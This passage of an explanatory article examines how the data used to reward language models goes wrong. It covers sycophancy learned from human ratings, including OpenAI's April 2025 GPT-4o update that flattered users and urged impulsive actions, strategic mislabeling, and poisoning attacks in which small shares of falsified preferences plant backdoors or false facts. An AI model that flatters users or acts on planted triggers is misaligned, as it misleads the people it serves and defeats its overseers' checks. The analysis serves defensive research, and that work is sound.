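Shapira and colleagues worked out the mechanism mathematically. In an idealised version of reinforcement learning, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β measures how hard training pushes towards high scores. Suppose a model agrees with the false belief about double doses 30 per cent of the time, and annotators prefer agreeing answers by 60 to 40. The reward model learns to score agreeing answers higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. With β at 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5, and the model agrees 39 per cent of the time. With β at 5, training multiplies the odds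 by 1.5 five times over, and the model agrees 76 per cent of the time. Training would not affect a model that never agreed with the belief, because its probability of agreeing would start at zero and stay there.

How strongly annotators prefer an answer matters, as well as how often they prefer it. If answers that agree with the user win nine kinds of comparison by 60 to 40 but lose a tenth kind by 98 to 2, the average score gap slightly favours answers that correct the user, and gentle training would make the model less sycophantic.

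Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models on prompts in which the user suggested a wrong answer. Each model scored 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers per prompt, and the agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. Sharma and colleagues had earlier found that the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2 chose the flattering answer over a bare correction 95 per cent of the time, and over an explained correction 45 per cent of the time for the hardest misconceptions. But Anthropic trained that reward model partly on AI judgements, so these rates are weak evidence of how human annotators would choose.

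Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, argue that most sycophancy is present before preference training. They tested three open models after each stage of training, on three measures of sycophancy. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, each model already had at least 92 per cent of its sycophancy score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others, and the average change over all nine was close to zero.

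This is good evidence against blaming preference labels for most of the sycophancy in those three models. It doesn't rule out human labels as a cause in general, because developers also train on AI-generated preferences, and the effect could be larger with other data. The choice of measure also matters. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) points out that counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't separate the effect of the user's claim from the model's initial confidence in its answer.

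### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

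Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong. It completed the release on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

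In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change its training techniques and standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. Three days later it said that it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let behaviour problems block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early. There is no sign that the thumbs-up ratings were fake or insincere.

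*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes internal documents about hundreds of contractors whom OpenAI pays to read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what the user wants, and then rate and critique several answers. The work is partly meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Because the contractors didn't write the prompts, they are less likely to share the user's mistaken beliefs. But according to one of the guides, answers should also be "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in style, and contractors have to decide how much warmth is appropriate. The second fault could arise if a contractor thinks an answer is right to agree with the user but marks it down because the client seems to want less agreement.

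### Giving the client what it wants

Developers have encouraged the second fault, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing annotators who agree with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI selected about 40 contractors for InstructGPT. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared the results with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement. They also considered sample answers the candidates wrote and which groups' sensitive speech the candidates felt able to identify. Meta was stricter in one of the tests in *Llama 2* (2023), requiring annotators to agree with the team on more than 26 of 31 questions. Current practice is less clear. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documentation, found no such details for GPT-4 or the work that followed it.

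Agreement of 75 per cent is a high threshold. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with each other only 73 per cent of the time, so a researcher might fail the test for annotators on similar material.

A test of agreement also can't distinguish candidates who share the researchers' judgement from those who are good at guessing it. Suppose a test has 40 comparisons and a pass mark of 30. A candidate who agrees with the researchers 65 per cent of the time has about a 12 per cent chance of passing by answering honestly. If the same candidate can correctly guess the researchers' choice 85 per cent of the time, guessing raises that chance to 97 per cent. Someone who gets the job that way has a reason to keep guessing. The example shows only that the incentive exists, and how many annotators respond to it is unknown.

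Annotators who extend the designers' judgement, one of the three roles Coyne distinguishes, are supposed to agree with the designers. Imitation works well for tone or company policy, where the designers' wishes settle the matter, but badly for the double dose. There, the designers presumably want to know whether the answer is safe, and an annotator who imitates their visible tastes will copy their mistakes too.

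Annotators can also follow the client's instructions and still produce labels that don't reflect what the client wants. During training, InstructGPT's annotators had to prioritize helpfulness to the user over truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations, the researchers put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". They explained that doing so during training would have required difficult design decisions, such as when the model should refuse a request. An annotator who faithfully applied the training instructions could therefore prefer an answer that the researchers would later mark down.

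### When everyone makes the same mistake

Developers often hope that several annotators will correct one another. Coyne notes that, for objective facts, reasoning in the style of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, can justify taking a majority vote. If five annotators judge independently and each is right 70 per cent of the time, the chance that at least three are right is

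10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.84

By the same reasoning, majority voting reduces accuracy when each annotator is right less than half the time. Suppose one answer is flattering but wrong, and the flattery lowers each annotator's accuracy to 40 per cent. The majority of five annotators is then right only 32 per cent of the time, and adding more annotators lowers that figure further.

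| Number of annotators | Majority right if each is right 70% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% |
| 5 | 84% | 32% |
| 25 | 98% | 15% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 2% |

The annotators in this example judge without copying or conspiring, but they share a weakness, so their errors fall on the same side. Comparing their labels would hardly reveal it. Two annotators who are each right 70 per cent of the time agree on 58 per cent of pairs. They agree on 52 per cent if each is right 40 per cent of the time, and on 58 per cent again if each is right 30 per cent of the time. The damage is also easy to miss in an overall score. If one pair in ten contains such flattery, the accuracy of the five-person majority across the whole batch falls only from 84 to 78 per cent.

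Whether flattery can push accuracy down to 40 per cent depends on the data. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was 6 points. An effect of that size would lower each annotator's accuracy from 70 to 64 per cent and that of a majority vote of five from 84 to 75 per cent, so the majority would still usually be right. But for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer won more than 61 per cent of the comparisons in which the answers differed in agreeableness. If the less agreeable answer was usually the better one, voters were right less than 39 per cent of the time.

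Annotators seem to share some errors even without flattery. In OpenAI's summarisation project, taking the majority choice of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. If their errors had been fully independent, agreement would have reached 81 per cent. The shortfall could partly reflect difficult pairs, on which everyone is close to guessing.

### What might help

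Fact-checking is the most direct remedy for a false claim. If a search engine raised each annotator's accuracy on flattering pairs from 40 to 60 per cent, a majority vote of five would be right 68 per cent of the time instead of 32. The crowdworkers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had no such help, so their choices don't show how well people would do with it. But pay per label discourages annotators from taking the time to look things up. Fact-checking also helps little with questions of judgement, such as whether a user was right to stop speaking to their sister.

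If the platform split annotation by subject, as Coyne proposes, annotator 217 could give answer A a high score for tone without endorsing its medical advice. But the scores may still influence each other. Naveed and Fain's participants trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default version (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5), although the accuracy-first version was much better at sticking to correct answers in the separate test. Separate scores also help only if training uses them. InstructGPT's annotators flagged made-up facts separately, but the reward model learned from their overall rankings.

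A platform could hide the user's opinion and show annotators only the question, "Does a double dose work faster?" This removes the cue to agree, but it doesn't help if the annotator holds the same false belief. It can also make a good answer look odd if the answer corrects a misunderstanding the annotator can't see. And an answer that opens with "You're right" reveals the user's opinion anyway.

Swapping the user's opinion may be a more useful test. The platform could show an annotator the same two answers twice, some weeks apart, once with a user who thinks double doses work faster and once with a user who thinks they are dangerous. The facts are the same both times, so an annotator whose choice follows the user's opinion is rewarding agreement. Repeating the pair with the same opinion would miss this. Both answers would have to fit both prompts.

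Experts know more, so a pharmacist would be unlikely to endorse the double dose. But medical expertise does not protect against flattery on other subjects, and even OpenAI's expert testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o but did not identify it. In the summarisation project, researchers who had discussed the comparisons agreed about 95 per cent of the time, but discussion among experts can spread a mistake as well as correct one.

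Developers can also act after the labels are collected. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest measuring separately how strongly the data favour agreement with valid claims and with invalid ones, then reweighting the data before training. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. They prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, the smallest sufficient penalty changes the trained model least. In the double-dose example, that penalty would be 0.41, enough to cancel the score gap. The method requires software that can recognise false beliefs and agreement with them, and the model may learn to exploit the software's mistakes. Even if the software made none, the model would still agree with the user about double doses 30 per cent of the time, as it did before preference training.

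## Labelers who misreport to steer the model

Some annotators make strategic misreports, which are labels they falsify because they care how the model turns out. The contractor who told 404 Media about deliberately picking the worst output wanted a worse model. Others might want a more cautious model, or one that favours a political party or a brand.

### Two, four and nine

Suppose three annotators decide how cautious a model should be about medical questions, and the developer uses the mean of the levels they ask for. They want levels of 2, 4 and 9. If all three answer honestly, the mean is 5. But the third annotator can raise it to 9 by reporting 21, because (2 + 4 + 21) / 3 = 9.

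Verifying the annotator's identity doesn't remove this incentive. The third annotator can read everything carefully and sign the 21 with their own key, and nobody can prove that they don't really want 21.

Limiting the scale to between 0 and 10 helps only partly. The third annotator can then report at most 10, which raises the mean to 5.33, but the other two can exaggerate too. If all three exaggerate as far as it helps them, they report 0, 2 and 10, and the mean is 4. All three reports are then false, and no annotator can do better by changing only their own.

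Using the median removes the incentive to misreport. The median of 2, 4 and 9 is 4, and it stays at 4 whatever the third annotator reports above 4. Reporting less than 4 would only move it further from 9. Likewise, the first annotator can't bring it closer to 2 by misreporting, and the second already has what they want. This works as long as each annotator prefers levels closer to their own ideal. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If the third annotator really did want 21, the median would still be 4.

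Preference labels contain no number to inflate, but annotators can exaggerate a preference by choosing one kind of answer more often. Someone who slightly prefers cautious answers might honestly pick them 60 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41 in the Bradley-Terry model. Picking them 95 per cent of the time raises the gap to 2.94.

An annotator can also lie about one answer to help another. In 2023 Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that standard RLHF implicitly combines conflicting preferences by the Borda count, a voting method that gives an option a point for each rival it beats on each ballot. Suppose five annotators compare answers A, B and C in pairs. Three prefer A to B to C, and two prefer B to A to C. Answer A wins 8 comparisons, B wins 7 and C wins none. If the two who prefer B falsely label C as better than A, A drops to 6 wins and B comes first with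 7. Every label that involves B is still honest, so an audit of those labels would find nothing wrong.

To steer a model deliberately by misreporting, annotators need some idea of the rule the developer uses to combine their labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand that rule.

### Strategyproofness and the worst case

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, put the problem in mathematical terms. Each of k annotators has a list of weights, θᵢ∗ for annotator i, for how much they value each feature of an answer, such as caution or detail. The annotator's utility Jᵢ(π) is the average reward, by those weights, that they would get from a model π. An honest annotator chooses between answers according to θᵢ∗, with some randomness, and so produces the dataset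 Dᵢ∗. A strategic one chooses as if they had other weights, θ̃ᵢ, and produces D̃ᵢ. Everybody else's labels are D₋ᵢ, and π̂ is the model that the training method produces from all the labels. The method is *strategyproof* if, for every annotator i, every D₋ᵢ and every false θ̃ᵢ,

E[Jᵢ(π̂(Dᵢ∗, D₋ᵢ))] ≥ E[Jᵢ(π̂(D̃ᵢ, D₋ᵢ))]

where E is the average over the randomness in the annotator's choices. In words, whatever the others do, nobody can expect to get a model they like better by answering as if they had different preferences.

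Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two published methods fail this test. One of them, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each annotator's weights and looks for the model with the highest total reward under cautious estimates. Suppose annotator 1 cares only about caution and annotator 2 only about detail. Style A scores 0.5 on both features, and style B scores 0.75 on caution and 0 on detail. With honest labels, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. But if annotator 1 pretends to dislike detail as much as they like caution, A's reported total falls to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.75, so B wins. Annotator 1's actual reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and annotator 2's falls from 0.5 to 0.

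The damage can be much greater. Suppose ten annotators each get a reward of 0.1 from style A and nothing from style B, while an eleventh gets nothing from A and 0.01 from B. Style B also has a feature that nobody cares about, such as British spelling. The eleventh annotator pretends to care about spelling as strongly as the method allows, which outweighs the other ten, so B wins. The total reward falls from 1 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues make the 0.01 smaller still to show that one strategic annotator can make the method's result almost arbitrarily bad.

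### The price of removing the incentive

A method can be strategyproof, meaning that nobody can manipulate it, and still be useless, for example if it ignores all the labels. Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore look at the *approximation ratio*, which is the total utility from the trained model divided by the highest total that any model could achieve. They prove that every strategyproof method has a worst-case ratio of at most 1/k, where k is the number of annotators. With ten annotators, any such method will in some cases achieve no more than about a tenth of the possible total.

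The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about elections. If voters may rank the candidates in any order and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, in which the same voter always decides the winner.

Kleine Buening and colleagues turn any election into a labelling problem with one prompt and one possible answer per candidate. Each annotator gets a reward of 1 from their favourite answer, slightly less than 1 from their second choice and almost nothing from the rest. A strategyproof training method would therefore also be a strategyproof voting rule. The theorem implies that such a method must either always follow the same annotator or only ever choose between the same two answers.

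Both methods can choose a very bad answer. Suppose annotator 1 ranks A first and B second, while the other nine rank B first and A last. A method that always follows annotator 1 picks A, whose total value to the annotators is about 1, although B's would be nearly 10. A method that only ever chooses between the same two answers can do even worse if everybody prefers the others.

Picking the dictator at random does not solve the problem. If all ten annotators have different favourites but share a second choice, any dictator's favourite gives a total of about 1, while the shared second choice gives nearly 10. The proof uses a 1978 extension of the theorem to cover methods that involve chance.

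The theorem does not apply to the median in the caution example because the annotators can't rank the levels in just any order. For example, an annotator who wants level 9 will not prefer level 2 to level 4.

### A median for many features

Kleine Buening and colleagues extend the median to models with many features, with a method called Pessimistic Median of MLEs. An MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes an annotator's recorded choices most probable. The method computes one for each annotator, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. The true weights could lie anywhere within the margins, so the medians also have a range of possible values. The method scores each candidate model by the least favourable median in that range, then picks the model with the best score.

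Suppose three annotators give caution weights of +2, +1 and −5. The mean is about −0.67, which favours the least cautious model, but the median is +1, which favours the most cautious one. The third annotator cannot change the median by falsely reporting a weight of −50.

The method depends on strong assumptions. Annotators' rewards must be weighted sums of known features, and their choices must follow the Bradley-Terry model. A model must also be able to vary each feature independently, so that each median determines only whether there should be more or less of one feature. Styles A and B would break this last assumption, because extra caution came only with less detail. Real models often face similar trade-offs.

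Under these assumptions, an annotator can gain at most about κᵢ√(d/n) by misreporting, where d is the number of features and n is the number of labels per annotator. The factor κᵢ is larger when the pairs the annotator saw provide little information about some of the possible models. Quadrupling the number of labels per annotator would halve this limit. Some incentive to misreport remains because a small estimation error can turn a slightly positive median negative.

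The trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most about √(d/k) + k√(d/n), leaving out constants and another factor for how well the pairs cover the best model. Adding annotators makes the first term smaller but the second larger. If the number of annotators doubles, keeping the second term the same takes four times as many labels from each annotator, or eight times as many in total.

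The first term relies on the median approaching the mean as more annotators join. This is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the middle, but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators give caution a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it +3. The mean is +0.6, so a more cautious model would give the highest total reward, but the median stays at −1 however many annotators there are.

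### From the worst case to real annotators

The eleventh annotator in the spelling example cared about the outcome, knew how the method worked, could guess what the other ten wanted and had enough influence to outweigh them all. Few contractors are in that position. On a project with ten thousand people, one person's labels make little difference, and labelers are probably more tempted to save time than to steer the model. Strategic misreports are more plausible on a panel of five medical experts, or where a company or campaign group has a stake in the answers and can get several of its people hired.

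Standard RLHF may also be harder to manipulate than the methods Kleine Buening and colleagues analysed. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study the usual approach, in which the developer pools all labels regardless of who made them. They prove that the resulting model has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. If annotators always pick the answer they prefer, without random errors, they can't express how strongly they feel, and pooled RLHF becomes strategyproof.

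This result differs from the example in which two annotators helped B by lying about C, because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that the finished model chooses between two answers at a time, with some randomness, and faces the same mix of comparisons as in training. Under those conditions, the lie hurts the two annotators more than it helps them, because the model gives C more often where it could have given A. If the developer instead trains the model hard towards the single highest-scoring answer, the lie works because B scores highest. The result is less reassuring for models trained this way.

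Wojtowicz and colleagues also used real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers to estimate how much is lost by requiring strategyproofness. The chatbot data came from 2,387 annotators. Following a randomly drawn annotator is strategyproof, and in these four datasets it lost only a limited share of the best possible total. In theory, the loss can be almost complete when a small group feels very strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite, but that pattern did not appear in the data. On kidneys and food donations, people mostly agreed about which features were good and differed in how much they cared. These calculations assume people's recorded choices were honest, so they don't show how often annotators would lie if they had a reason to.

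### Reweighting and charging annotators

A developer can also make a labeler's influence depend on past accuracy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) considers a navigation app that asks drivers whether a route is congested. Each driver reports a probability, and the platform combines the reports into training data, weighting some drivers more than others. Road sensors later show whether the route was congested, and the platform adjusts the drivers' weights based on how accurate their reports were.

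A poorly designed rule for adjusting workers' weights rewards exaggeration. In one of Hao and Duan's examples, drivers report the probability of congestion, and the truth is counted as 1 if there is congestion and 0 if there isn't. A driver gets a weight of 1 if the report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A driver who believes there is a 60 per cent chance of congestion can expect a weight of 0.3 from reporting 60 per cent, but 0.6 from reporting 80 per cent.

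Hao and Duan instead multiply each worker's weight by 1 − α × (average squared error), where α is a small number. The same driver's expected squared error is 0.24 for an honest report of 60 per cent, 0.28 for a report of 80 and 0.4 for a report of 100. Honesty gives the smallest expected error, so workers who want as much weight as possible have no reason to lie.

They also prove that over T rounds with N workers, the platform's total error exceeds that of the best single worker by at most 3√(T ln N / 2). With five workers, that bound is about 0.12 per round over 500 rounds and 0.012 over 50,000. Other common methods do worse in their setting. Rewarding workers for agreeing with the majority encourages them to follow it, and taking the median never identifies the most accurate worker.

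In a simulation with five workers, the most accurate one held over 90 per cent of the total weight after 500 rounds. Hao and Duan also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to tell whether radio channels were busy, and their method outperformed all the others they tested. However, the workers' beliefs in that test came from radio measurements, not people's opinions.

The method depends on someone learning the truth later, and Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing lacks such a check. It might work for medicine doses, but no later measurement can show whether an answer strikes the right tone. The method also assumes that workers want influence for its own sake or for the money it brings. Kleine Buening and colleagues, commenting on an earlier version of this work, argue that people care more about how the final model behaves. Someone who wanted to change that behavior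 could report honestly until they had most of the weight, then lie about the one subject that mattered to them.

Other researchers propose charging participants for their influence. Several of these schemes adapt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which makes each participant pay for the loss their report causes the others. Suppose three hospitals share a model and have to choose between two styles. Style A is worth $40 to one hospital and $30 to another, and style B is worth $50 to the third. With honest reports, A wins by $70 to $50. If the third hospital claims B is worth $80, B wins, but the hospital has to pay the $70 the others lose, which is $20 more than B is worth to it.

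Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Charges might work for hospitals that commission a model together, but annotators expect to be paid for their work, and few could say what a style of answer is worth to them in dollars.

### How much poisoned data it takes

Experiments show that deliberately falsifying a small share of preference data can change a model's behaviour. *SAFER* (2025) summarises two such results. In one, poisoning 0.5 per cent of a preference dataset planted harmful backdoors in language models trained with direct preference optimization (DPO). A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger. In the other, flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels manipulated the models.

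In a dataset of 100,000 labels, 0.3 per cent is 300 labels, which somebody who labels 1,000 pairs a week could complete in less than two days. But the researchers could choose which labels to flip from the whole dataset, whereas an annotator sees only the pairs that the platform assigns. If those 300 labels were scattered at random, an annotator who handled 1,000 pairs would see about three of them.

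Theoretical work suggests that some goals require far more false data. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, calculate how many false comparisons an attacker must add to make a model behave almost exactly as intended. Their results also suggest that the further this target is from the original model, the more DPO tends to stay near the original under attack, compared with RLHF that uses a reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, describe the number of added pairs as proportional to the size of the original dataset. They also prove that an attacker who flips existing labels instead needs a minimum number of flips, which rises with how strongly the honest labels favour different behaviour.

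These results are consistent with the experiments. Growth in proportion to the dataset means a constant share of it, which could be large or small. The theory also covers simplified models and an attacker who wants to control the model's behaviour in general, while a backdoor changes it only on certain prompts. Yang, Xu and Lai have since proposed a training method that limits the damage from a given number of flipped labels without needing to find them (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, 2026).

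### What signatures contribute

If an outsider without the signing keys altered the 300 most damaging labels in a database, signature checks would expose the changes. To avoid detection, the attacker would have to recruit annotators or become one, and work with whatever pairs the platform assigns.

Signed labels also let a developer trace a problem afterwards. If a model turns out to give reckless answers about medicine doses, the developer can look up who labeled the relevant pairs, remove a suspect's labels and retrain. The pessimistic median relies on the same link between labels and people, because it estimates each annotator's weights separately.

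But tracing a label to a person doesn't reveal their motive. Suppose annotators pick the cautious answer 80 per cent of the time on average, and one picks it in only 8 of 20 comparisons. Someone who judged like the rest would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking it so rarely, so a project with 10,000 annotators would produce about one such person by chance alone. Others would stand out because they sincerely disagree with the majority, and their labels could look exactly like a saboteur's.

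If the platform also blocks Sybil accounts, it can limit how much influence one person has. The median stopped the third annotator from gaining by exaggeration, but if they opened two more accounts and reported 9 from each, the reports would be 2, 4, 9, 9 and 9, and the median would rise from 4 to 9. With pooled labels, a limit of 1,000 per person in a dataset of 100,000 would cap each person's share at 1 per cent. These limits don't apply to ordinary users whose ratings also feed into training, and they don't stop annotators from working together. Two friends who joined the project, passed every identity check and reported 9 as a favour would have the same effect as two fake accounts.

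## User clicks and machine-computed rewards

Much of the data that developers use to reward models comes from sources other than hired annotators, including users who rate the answers they get, AI models that compare answers, and automatic tests. A developer can sign all of this data, but what a valid signature proves depends on the source.

### Ratings from people with no contract

Suppose a chatbot user asks how much of a medicine to take and gives the answer a thumbs-up. The platform can sign a record that this account rated this answer at this time. The account may be free and a day old, and its owner hasn't agreed to any instructions about what the rating means. The user may have clicked because the answer was correct, polite or quick, or may have clicked by accident. The ratings behind OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, seem to have been genuine.

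One advantage of user ratings is that users often know more about their own questions than a hired annotator would. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) starts from this assumption. The assumption is plausible for a programmer who can run the suggested code, but less so for someone who asks about a dose because they don't know it.

The usual audits don't work on users. Users write their own prompts, so the platform has no answer key, and having experts review so many different questions would cost too much. The platform also can't require users to judge the same pair twice, and because users are unpaid, it can't penalize bad labels by withholding a bonus.

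### A weaker model as a test of care

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. Usually the same model writes both. Cai and Li propose using two models, one of which is known to be stronger. A user who reads the answers should pick the stronger model's answer more often than not, while a user who clicks at random will pick each model about equally often. The platform can estimate how careful a user is from these choices, without looking at the prompts or the answers.

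The formula has the same form as the one for careless annotators, with η again standing for the probability of judging carefully:

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = ½ + η(μ − ½)

where μ is how often the stronger model's answer wins when people judge carefully. For one pair of models that Cai and Li tested, μ was 0.74. A fully careful user would then pick the stronger model 74 per cent of the time, and one with an η of 0.2 would pick it about 55 per cent of the time.

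The platform doesn't know anyone's η in advance, so it uses expectation-maximisation. It starts with a guess about how carefulness varies across users, uses each person's choices to estimate how careful that person is, revises the guess to fit those estimates, and repeats until the guess barely changes. Cai and Li prove that, if μ is known and the same for everyone, the estimated distribution approaches the true one as the numbers of users and ratings grow.

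Suppose that 80 per cent of users have an η of 0.98 and the rest have an η of 0.2, as in one of the populations Cai and Li simulated, and that μ is 0.74. A user who picks the stronger model in 35 of 50 comparisons has a 97 per cent chance of belonging to the careful group, whose η is 0.98. At 30 of 50 the chance is 38 per cent, and at 25 it is 1 per cent. Shorter records are much less informative. A user who picks the stronger model in 6 of 10 comparisons still has a 73 per cent chance of being careful. The method therefore needs long-lived accounts, and anyone who keeps opening new ones can avoid it.

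Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users who each gave 50 ratings. They kept the ratings of the 80 per cent of users who seemed most careful and used them to train a small open model. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the same model before training. The last column shows what filtering would achieve if the platform knew exactly how careful each user was.

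| How often the stronger model wins (μ) | All ratings | Filtered ratings | Perfect filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 58% | 64% | 67% |
| 74% | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| 50% | 59% | 59% | 67% |

The method cannot spot careless users when the two models are equally good. A very large gap in quality makes these users easier to spot, but Cai and Li cite earlier work which found that training suffers when the losing answers are too weak. Any gap also means that users who take part in these comparisons keep seeing answers from an inferior model.

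These results come from a simulation without real users. A reward model stood in for careful users, who always picked the answer it scored higher. Real users may have good reasons to prefer the weaker model, perhaps because its answers are shorter, but the method would class them as careless. If the ratings are meant to give users a say in how the model behaves, which is Coyne's authority role, the filter would take that say away from people who disagree with the developer about which model is better.

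The developer also has to find μ by some other means, because a user who picks the stronger model 60 per cent of the time could be fully careful with a μ of 0.6, or mostly guessing with a μ of 1. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs. With 50 pairs, an estimate of 0.74 could easily be off by 12 points. If the true figure were 0.62, a fully careful user would seem careful only half the time. That error would affect all users equally, so the platform could still pick out the most careful 80 per cent.

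Differences in μ between users are more serious. Someone who asks only easy questions, which both models answer well, will pick each model about equally often, however carefully they read the answers. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account.

### False facts from genuine clicks

A user can also give feedback in order to change what the model tells other people. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found that a single user could lastingly change a model using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes. They got models to assert invented facts, write insecure code and produce plausible but false financial news. The models' general abilities did not suffer, and the attack worked with two training methods.

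It is unclear how far this applies to a popular chatbot. The researchers trained two small open models, and in a main set of experiments the malicious feedback made up 10 per cent of 2,000 training examples. One user among millions would supply a far smaller share. But Hillel and colleagues cite findings that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share of the data, in which case a larger dataset would offer little protection. The theoretical work on poisoned preference data suggests the opposite, at least for attackers who want to control a model's general behaviour.

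All of this feedback would pass a signature check, because the account really did submit it. It might also pass Cai and Li's filter if the attacker rated everything else carefully. Once somebody noticed the false facts, the developer could still use account records to help trace the ratings behind them, as with paid annotators.

### Verdicts from AI judges

Developers also use AI models as judges to compare answers, which is faster and cheaper than paying people. A signed record of the verdict can include the judge model's name and version, the exact prompt, and the settings. These details are more useful than the same details about a person, because an auditor can rerun the judge on the same pair of answers but can't repeat an annotator's first reading.

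Repeating the computation may not give the same result, because hosted models can give different outputs for the same input. A company may also update a model without changing its name, or withdraw it. For others to check the record years later, the developer would need to keep the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and put their hash in the record.

The record should include the judge model's prompt, because changing it can change the verdicts. Hillel and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether answers contained the planted falsehoods. They reviewed most of its verdicts by hand in early tests and used the inconsistent ones to improve the prompt. In the final check, they agreed with every verdict they reviewed.

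That judge, like the AI grader in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' sycophancy study, was given a fairly narrow question, and the researchers had checked it on that question. A model that reliably spots a particular falsehood may be much worse at choosing between two sound answers. Careful people often disagree about such pairs, so there may be no agreed verdict to test the model against.

An auditor can look for some biases by changing the input. Suppose a judge picks the better answer 80 per cent of the time when that answer comes first, but only 60 per cent of the time when it comes second. With a random order, it is right 70 per cent of the time. If the developer runs every pair in both orders and the errors are independent, the judge is right both times on 48 per cent of pairs, wrong both times on 8 per cent, and inconsistent on the other 44 per cent. Keeping only the consistent verdicts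 raises accuracy to 86 per cent but discards 44 per cent of the pairs. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because a pair that is hard in one order is usually hard in the other, so the gain would be smaller.

Swapping the order of the answers doesn't reveal a judge's bias toward confident wording, because the judge would choose the more confident answer in either position. Such a bias can also do more damage in an AI judge than in a human annotator, because the annotator might affect only a thousand labels while the AI judge affects every pair in the dataset.

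Asking the same AI judge repeatedly doesn't help either. If the developer sets the judge to always give its most likely verdict, 100 runs produce 100 votes for the same answer, and the last 99 add no information even if the developer signs them all. A reward model learns the score gap between two answers from how annotators split. Because these votes are unanimous, the gap that best fits them is infinite, and only the limits built into training keep it finite.

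### Tests that anyone can re-run

When a model writes computer code, the developer can often use unit tests instead of a judge. A unit test is a short program that runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A simple grader gives a reward of 1 if the code passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

If the grader is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same result, other people can check a reward without trusting whoever signed the record, which no signature on a human label makes possible. The developer publishes hashes of the code, the tests and the software that ran them. Anyone with the files can check them against the hashes, run the tests again and compare the result with the recorded reward. A random sample is often enough. If somebody had falsified 1 per cent of a million rewards, re-running the tests for 300 chosen at random would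 catch at least one false reward about 95 per cent of the time.

Some tests can give different results when rerun because they depend on the clock, random numbers or a website that may change. Secrecy can also prevent outsiders from repeating a result. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests on AI models, keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Developers have the same reason to hide their graders' tests, but they could let an auditor run them in confidence.

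### A program that passes by knowing the tests

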